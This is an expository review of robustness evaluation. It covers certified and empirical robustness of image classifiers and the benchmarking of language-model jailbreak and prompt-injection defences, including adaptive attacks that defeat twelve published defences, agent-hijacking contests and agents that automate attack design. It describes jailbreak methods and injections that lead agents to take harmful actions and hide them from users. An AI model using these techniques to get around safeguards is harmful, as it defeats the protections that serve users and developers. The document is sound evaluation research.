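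Bound propagation is much faster. It computes the range of values that each layer can produce, then feeds those ranges into the next layer. Suppose a small network takes the picture (0.50, 0.20), computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and has the margin u + v − 0.80. At a budget of 0.08, u lies between 0.54 and 0.86 and v between 0.14 and 0.46. The lower bound on the margin is 0.54 + 0.14 − 0.80 = −0.12, so the method can't prove that the picture is robust. The picture is robust, though, because u + v = 2x₁ and the true lowest margin is 2 × 0.42 − 0.80 = 0.04. The bound is too low because it adds the smallest u, which requires a low x₂, to the smallest v, which requires a high x₂, and x₂ can't be both at once.

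Another method, as *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the margin is m and can change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the bounds for the layers gives a bound on K for the whole network, but this bound can be far too high unless the designers choose the layers with this in mind.

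Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it cannot change within an ℓ₂ distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.58. The probability has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

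### How wide the interval is

Certified training builds these bounds into the training loss so that the finished network is easier to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced one such method, CC-Dist, in which the network also learns from an adversarially trained "teacher". *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced another, AD-CERT. All budgets below are in the ℓ∞ norm.

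| Model and test | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| CC-Dist, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |
| CC-Dist's teacher, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | about 42 |

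The teacher's certified figure comes from the first 500 test images. It doesn't mean that an attack would succeed on all of them, only that the verifier found no proof within its limit of 600 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues gave their own teachers 1,000 seconds per image and verified none of the first ten. (Small samples can also confuse the comparison. On TinyImageNet, one of De Palma's CC-Dist networks has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.30%, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same images.)

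The networks with narrow intervals are much less accurate. CC-Dist classifies 55.18% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for 8/255, compared with about 78% for its teacher. Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of RobustBench because it often greatly underestimates robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certified.

Proofs can settle some comparisons on CIFAR-10. SortNet, a specialised architecture, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. Eleven of the 25 models in the 2020 re-evaluation scored less than that under AutoAttack, so SortNet is certainly more robust than all eleven. One of them is Zhang and Xu's model, which had the highest published score of the 25.

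There is no such proof that RobustBench's leader, at 73.71%, is more robust than SortNet. But SortNet's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 54.84%, so the order is wrong only if the attacks on the leader missed adversarial examples on almost a fifth of the test images. AutoAttack has made errors of about that size on defences with masked gradients, but its known errors on ordinary adversarially trained networks are tiny.

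For full-size ImageNet pictures, the main certificates use the ℓ₂ norm. Hu and colleagues scaled their method to networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type at an ℓ₂ budget of 1. Their result can't be combined with the leaderboard's ℓ∞ scores, because changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255 moves it an ℓ₂ distance of about 6.1, far beyond the certified budget. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots ℓ₂ certificates beside accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and finds a wide gap on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the gap does not give an interval for robust accuracy under either norm, because each curve bounds accuracy under a different one.

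### Trained networks and training methods

Even a proved lead applies only to one trained network. Papers usually credit the method, but training the same method again with another random seed gives a different network, which may not have the same lead.

De Palma trained CC-Dist and its predecessor, CC-IBP, six times each on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 64.43% certified accuracy and CC-IBP averaged 63.51%, with 95% intervals of about ±0.25 points, so the improvement is probably real. At 8/255, the averages were 35.05% and 34.89%, with intervals of ±0.50 and ±0.39 points, so the difference could easily be chance. An interval of ±0.50 points for the average of six runs implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about half a point. That is more than the 0.32 points by which AD-CERT leads CC-Dist at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' main comparison. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial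 Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) applies a t-test to AutoAttack scores from repeated trials with and without its new method, which is the right precaution for a small gain.

The choice of baseline result can affect a gap more than the seed does. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.48 points above the 64.60% De Palma obtained with CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own code, it reached 59.80%, and AD-CERT's lead grew to 5.40 points. They acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. The smaller lead is the safer estimate because CC-Dist's own developer tuned that baseline.

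Differences in training data and network size also make entries harder to compare. In early 2021, the first and third places on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table came from the same paper, with 66.56% and 64.58%. The two networks had different architectures, and only the first used what the leaderboard counts as extra data. The third was trained on additional synthetic images, but the leaderboard listed it as using no extra data. Croce and colleagues mark extra data because it gives "a clear advantage", but a reader who filters by that column would still be comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

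An entry can also build on another team's network. Wang's final stage added 1.6 to 5.6 points to four existing CIFAR-10 networks, and those gains are better evidence about the method than the total scores are.

### What a scaling study separates

The leader's own developers studied how much of such a score comes from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept the training method and the type of network nearly fixed. They varied the number of parameters from 6 million to 316 million, the number of synthetic training images from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of those images. Over more than 200 training runs, they fitted formulas such as

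loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on the quality of the images.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%. Dividing the computation differently between network size and training images gained 0.90 points with essentially the same method, although slightly better synthetic images may have helped. By comparison, another team had earlier gained 0.38 points by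 redesigning the network.

A bigger network and more computation then raised the score to 73.71%, which accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.0 points between the old record and the new one. A new training method that beats the old record by two points is therefore not necessarily better than the old method. Showing that it is better would require comparing the two methods at the same amount of computation, with N and D chosen well for both.

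The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude, and it is based on one family of networks and one dataset. The exact figure deserves little trust, but two of the formulas they tried could be extended to perfect synthetic data, and under both, some loss would remain at any scale.

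### Images that people also misread

Part of that remaining loss may come from the test itself. The 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong before the attack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images and then the originals. Their accuracy averaged 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

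Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, apparently because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too unclear to classify. An attack can evidently make an image look to people like another class within 8/255, even though real CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart.

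Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 7,371/9,273 = 79.49%. The correction is much larger than the gaps between leading models, but it should not be applied to the whole leaderboard. Only three raters, all from the same team, checked the images, and they saw only those that the network had got wrong, so removing images could only raise its score. The network may also have received credit for keeping the original label on other images that no longer matched it. AutoAttack also produces different altered images for each model, so the same 727 can't simply be deleted from a rival's test. A fair comparison would need raters who don't know which model is being tested to judge the altered images from both models, including those that the models classified correctly.

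## Can defences of language models be ranked in the same way?

An image classifier's answer is usually right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether a language model's text is harmful. Attackers of language models also have different goals. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email, to make the model do things the user never asked for. A defence may work against jailbreaks and fail against prompt injections, so the two need separate rankings.

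### What the image protocols relied on

PGD can follow the gradient by changing each pixel of an image slightly. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no token is a slightly altered version of another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who adds 20 tokens to a request can choose from about 10⁹⁰ combinations. GCG, a gradient attack on text, uses gradients only to suggest replacements and then has to test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one short addition. By comparison, AutoAttack needs at most 9,727 passes per image.

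Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. An attacker may rewrite the whole request as long as it still aims at the forbidden answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this removes a useful check. An image attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so one that fails is broken. Attacks on text already have an unlimited budget, yet automated ones often fail even on undefended models that people can jailbreak by hand.

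Many of the most widely used models are closed, so outsiders can't compute gradients. They also can't see whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, and the developer may change either at any time. Schwinn and colleagues describe proprietary models that began to resist an attack soon after it was published. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had fixed the underlying weakness or only hidden it.

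### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Researchers need a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. The first counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the language model Qwen3, which followed the instructions of a published scoring method called StrongREJECT:

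score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so an answer rated 3 on both scales just fails.

These are the average success rates of four of the methods over the three models:

| Jailbreak method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
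| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception, a fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP, persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first and third judges rank these four methods in exactly opposite orders. Translation scored so well with the first judge partly because the models misunderstood the task. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker either. Their study is small and they don't claim statistical significance, but a 93-point difference between judges is unlikely to be due to chance.

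Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

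An image classifier's measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A language model's score gives no such bound unless someone has checked the judge, because the judge's mistakes can raise or lower the score. False positives become more common when a tester collects many responses to each request and counts the attack as successful if the judge labels any of them harmful. If the judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses and the tester collects 100 independent responses per request, the tester will count 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

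### How the number of attempts changes a success rate

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the attacker repeats it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

In this invented example, Model A always answers a fifth of the harmful requests and never answers the rest. Model B answers each harmful request 5% of the time. The table gives the share of requests that each model answers at least once.

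| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |

Model B looks four times as safe as the other model after one attempt but much less safe after ten. The number of attempts is therefore rather like the perturbation budget for images, and attack success curves can also cross as it increases.

Published comparisons don't always keep the number of attempts equal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The first figure is based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

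Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to the small open model Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. When they took the best of 50 responses sampled with high randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded, compared with a published figure of 31% for a single response. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from making repeated attempts.

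Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect on the same model with their own 50 requests. None of the requests succeeded when the model gave one response to each. When it gave 100 responses to each, half succeeded according to the Qwen3 judge, all succeeded according to the list of refusal phrases, and about 42% succeeded according to an informal reading by hand.

Models can also become harder to rank when attackers get more attempts. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, in a public contest run by the company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute. They then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in nearly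 all scenarios on most models.

### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo

Three benchmarks appear in many papers on language-model defences: HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which cover jailbreaks, and AgentDojo, which covers prompt injection. Each fixes a different part of the protocol.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | A set of harmful requests | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | User tasks and attacker tasks in simulated workplaces |
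| Target models | Chosen by the tester | Two required, two optional | Chosen by the tester |
| Who decides success | A trained classifier | A fixed language model | A program that checks what the agent did |
| Attacks | Chosen by the tester | Submitted, with the exact text | A fixed set, which testers can replace |

JailbreakBench comes closest to the MNIST challenge. Contestants submit one text for each harmful request and each required model, and the project stores the texts so that others can test them again. It can count the queries used to find each text but doesn't limit them. It includes harmless requests to help identify models that resist attacks by refusing everything, which would make them useless. The project provides 300 responses with verdicts from three people and four automated judges, so anyone can measure how often the automated judges make mistakes.

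AgentDojo avoids most arguments about harmfulness. An agent either sent the attacker's email or it didn't, and a program can usually tell.

Using a fixed set of test items helps only if the items measure the right thing. The study of 17 jailbreak methods treated ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break it. HarmBench includes copyright among its harms, and Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to refuse such requests. A score combined across harms therefore reflects both a model's resistance to attack and its developer's choice of rules.

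It is unclear whether anyone still maintains a public board for HarmBench, JailbreakBench or AgentDojo in 2026. JailbreakBench's 2025 rules required attacks on Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, both released in 2023, so even an active board with those rules would mostly rank attacks on outdated models. Gray Swan has announced plans for regular updates. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard refreshed by new contests, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) said in March, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, that they would try to update their benchmark every quarter.

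### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Fixed attacks such as AgentDojo's are not tailored to the defence being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, much as other teams had done for image defences.

They used four families of attack. Gradient methods search directly for effective tokens. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that score well. Search methods keep the most promising prompts and ask a language model to vary them. The fourth family was attacks written by people. For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best, ran them with large amounts of computation, and checked the successes by hand.

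The table gives the highest success rate that an automated attack reached against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | AgentDojo | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | AgentDojo | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | HarmBench | 98% |
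| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | HarmBench | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Printing a set phrase | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | AgentDojo | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret task | OpenPromptInject | above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
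| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | AgentDojo | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Under AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign reported 2% on the same benchmark. These static scores differ by only about a percentage point, yet all three defences failed at least 95% of the time against adaptive attacks.

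Nasr and colleagues warn against reading the last column as a new ranking with PIGuard in first place. The defences faced different tests and different attacks, and the team wanted to find out whether each could be broken, not which was best. The results also depend heavily on the attack. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with its full design. The experiment can't show whether PIGuard's 71% reflects a real advantage or would rise to the level of the others after another week of work on the attack.

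The human attackers were more than 500 contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset where the team also ran the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants succeeded every time. The search therefore missed attacks that worked, and a defence tested only with it would have looked safer than it was. Because the comparison pools hundreds of people against one algorithm, it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search.

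### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers are trying to measure too much at once. In a typical test, researchers collect many kinds of harmful request, attack a model using a proxy for harm, and then have a judge interpret the answers. Changing any part can alter the score, so a reader can't tell whether a new attack searches better or merely suits the judge.

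Schwinn and colleagues propose adding narrower tests whose results are easy to check. For example, developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Attackers would then try to extract the key, and no judge would be needed to decide whether they had succeeded. Better still, the designers know that a successful input exists, so any failure must be due to a weakness in the attack, which is seldom certain in image tests. They also want researchers to concentrate on open models with fixed versions and to build shared leaderboards.

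They discuss several objections themselves. Deployed systems combine a model with filters and monitoring, and a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses in how the parts interact. People have also found that simple rewording, such as putting a request in the past tense, gets past many models. Automated attacks had missed this, and a narrow test might have too. New uses of language models keep creating threats that nobody has defined yet, and a simple test may be out of date within a year. Finally, defenders can make use of the meaning of text, because a filter can recognise a harmful answer in a way that isn't possible for a wrong image label.

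These objections count more against using simple tests to choose a defence than against using them to compare attacks. If one algorithm finds the hidden key in 1,000 queries and another needs 100,000, that is useful to know even if no real system hides keys this way. Simple scores can still mislead. StruQ's developers had tested whether an attacker could make the model print a set phrase, which is easy to measure. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. They noticed this only by looking at the attacks. Agent benchmarks may offer a compromise, since a program can check whether an agent deleted a file in a fairly realistic task.

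Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outside teams would rarely break language-model defences the way they had broken image defences, because the work requires so many resources. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of these defences in one study, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few university groups could do the same for every new defence.

### Thirteen models in one contest

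A contest can give many models the same attackers, tasks and judges. Dziemian and colleagues describe one that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through emails, code and web pages. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer to the user. A program checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and a language-model judge assessed the answer in 34.

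The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models in the contest and employees among the paper's authors, while Google had no author. The contest hid the models' names from participants, so they could not deliberately go easier on one company's model, but the companies could still have influenced the choice of scenarios.

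Because participants chose which models to attack and how often, Dziemian and colleagues compared the models on equal terms by selecting 2,679 successful attacks and running them on every model, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't read images. Claude Opus 4.5 again came first, with attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the weakest, at 53% to Gemini's 45%. Gemini had come last in the contest in large part because of scenarios in which the agent controls a computer through screenshots. Attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, which three of its rivals never faced.

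The replay has its own bias, which favours strong models. It took up to nine attacks per model and scenario, so more of them came from weaker models, and attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

The large number of attempts also makes the results look more precise than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0%. If every attempt were independent, a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the attempts are not independent, because contestants reuse attacks that work. One person wrote 63 closely related attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had spent more time on a different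 model, its score could have changed noticeably. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is too large to be explained this way, especially since the replay results support it, but gaps of a few tenths of a point may not be.

### Three versions under the same attacks

Automated attacks can give each model the same number of attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Franco works at AI4I, an Italian research institute, and used the institute's own testing software. All three models faced the same 7,826 harmful requests under PAP, which rewords a request once, and TAP, which keeps revising it based on the model's replies. Five language models from five other companies judged the apparent successes, and a jailbreak counted if at least four agreed.

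| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both, four of five judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both, one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust in every row, but the order of the other two is less certain. Under TAP they differ by only 18 requests, and Opus 4.8 becomes the weakest if one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful. Opus 4.8 also did much worse than either Fable model on cybersecurity requests, so a test with more of those could reverse their overall order too.

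Because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, the attacks on it also came from a newer model. This makes the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cleaner than any comparison with Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain all the differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Fable 5.1 did better on child-safety requests under TAP. The two versions probably do differ, but the size of the difference will be uncertain until someone attacks Fable 5 with the newer model.

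Much of Fable 5's lead comes from returning no text at all. It returned some text in only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 9.74% on Fable 5 and 10.13% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP is mostly due to a higher refusal rate. But each model replied to a different set of prompts, so these adjusted rates don't compare the models on the same test. An empty reply is also a good defence for someone who only wants to prevent harmful answers. Whether it is good for ordinary users depends on how often Fable 5 also returns nothing to harmless requests, which is unknown here because all 7,826 requests were harmful.

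## Can AI agents give every defence an equally strong attack?

AutoAttack runs the same test on every image classifier, without tailoring it to any of them. Adaptive attacks are tailored, but their scores are hard to compare because the people who build them differ in skill and time spent. Tests of language-model defences have the same problem. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, describes attacks optimised against that defence and then replayed unchanged on rival defences. The paper warns that the results may understate how vulnerable the rivals are.

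A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and revise them after seeing the results. If the same agent designs an attack for each defence, with the same instructions and budget, each attack is tailored through a standard procedure. Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated dates from 2020, before such agents existed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar approach to defences for agents that browse the web, refining the attacks separately for each defence and carrying nothing over between defences.

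### How AutoAdvExBench works

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defences. The team began with 612,495 research papers posted online over ten years. A simple text classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and the language model GPT-4o then narrowed them to 1,652 that might describe defences. From these, the team manually selected 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing documentation. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations, since some papers proposed several defences and other researchers had reimplemented some defences.

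The team added 24 defences from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness. These also come from the literature, but the course's developers rewrote them to be as short and easy to analyse as possible. Comparing results on the two sets separates the difficulty of attacking a defence from the difficulty of working with messy research code.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. As in the MNIST challenge, only the returned images are scored, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

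Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the robust accuracy of every defence in sorted order. For a single number, they suggest the average robust accuracy or the number of broken defences. A defence is broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy, so a model with 90% clean accuracy is broken below 45%. A defence whose true robust accuracy is more than half its clean accuracy can never count as broken, however strong the attack. The collection includes adversarially trained models such as TRADES, so even a perfect attacker would probably break well under 100% of the defences.

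The benchmark measures how capable an agent is and doesn't limit computation or the number of attempts. Anyone who wanted to rank the defences with it would have to add such limits.

### The scores from 2025

When Carlini and colleagues gave a language model each defence's paper and code and asked for an attack, it broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. They then built an agent that works through four steps: run the defended model correctly, make it differentiable, try the one-step attack FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extend that to an iterative attack. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations the agent got through at each step, using two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

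| Step | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 6 | 11 |

Sonnet 3.5 broke more of the teaching versions than Sonnet 3.7 (75% against 54%) but fewer of the real implementations (13% against 21%). The paper's counts of the real implementations that Sonnet 3.5 broke vary between six and nine of the 51.

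Half of Sonnet 3.7's 40 failures came at the first step, before the strength of the defence could affect the result. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Ranking defences by these agents' attacks would have made the ones with old code look robust.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version of the paper they presented at a conference in July. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching versions and 30% of the real implementations, and several agents combined broke 87% and 37%.

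All these scores are out of date, and the 37% doesn't show what agents can do at the end of 2026. The project's public table of attack records, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers only GPT-4o, o1, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and even Opus 4 is well over a year old.

### One agent, unequal attacks

The 2025 results are still useful for testing the idea of a standard attacker, because human experts had attacked some of the same defences. The table below shows the accuracy left after each attack, with the human results from earlier re-evaluations in the last column.

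| Defence | No attack | GPT-4o | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 85.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | – | 0.16% |
| Shi and colleagues | 86.5% | 9.0% | 63.8% | 6.4% | – | 3.7% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 85.3% | 86.8% | – | – | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | – | – | – | 83.7% | 11.3% |

If Sonnet 3.5 were the standard attacker, Shi and colleagues' defence would beat k-WTA by almost 62 percentage points of robust accuracy. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 reduced both defences to 10% or less and put k-WTA slightly ahead. Sonnet 3.5 had found a good attack on k-WTA but not on Shi and colleagues' defence. The same agent can miss many more adversarial examples on one defence than on another, just as the same version of PGD can.

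On k-WTA, the agents' tailored attacks probably beat AutoAttack, the standard attack. AutoAttack had left a k-WTA network with 18.50% accuracy, and three of the agents in the table got well below that, though the comparison is rough because the networks and images differ between the studies. Attacks by Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.51 per defence. On the last two defences in the table, the agents achieved almost nothing where human experts had found large weaknesses.

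Small changes to an agent can matter as much as the choice of model. Sonnet 3.7 reduced the accuracy of a defence called SABRE from 99.8% to 3.1%, but only to 98.9% with its reasoning mode switched on. When Carlini and colleagues had a second model, o3-mini, advise Sonnet 3.5 after every five actions, the accuracy of the k-WTA defence under attack rose from 2.0% to 58.4%, which means the attack became weaker.

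It is also unclear what an equal budget would mean. Some defences, such as Yoon and colleagues' purifier, make classification much slower. An agent with a fixed amount of computation can therefore try far fewer ideas on the purifier than on an ordinary network, while an agent with a fixed number of queries needs far more computation to test the purifier.

### Claudini's comparison of attacks

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve attack algorithms and compared the new algorithms with existing ones. In March 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of more than 30 white-box attacks on language models. The agent repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, implemented it, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

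For most of the development, the task was to find 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task tests only how well an algorithm searches. A solution is known to exist, because an instruction to repeat the ten tokens would work. Schwinn and colleagues had asked for tests like this, where a failure must be due to the attack.

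Every attack had the same limit on floating-point operations. Panfilov and colleagues estimate these as

forward pass = 2N(i + o), backward pass = 4N(i + o),

where N is the number of model parameters outside the embedding layers and i + o is the number of input and output tokens. For 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, a forward and a backward pass together take about 10¹² operations. The limit of 10¹⁷ therefore allows about 95,000 such pairs, or about 286,000 forward passes for an attack that uses no gradients. The limit applies to each run of an attack and leaves out the computation that went into designing it.

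The study also addresses the uneven tuning that distorts many comparisons. Optuna, a tuning program, ran 100 trials on each of the 25 strongest existing attacks to find better settings, or 2,500 trials in total. The agent had about 100 experiments. The final tests used random targets that neither Optuna nor the agent had used before, on five models, two of which the agent had not used in development.

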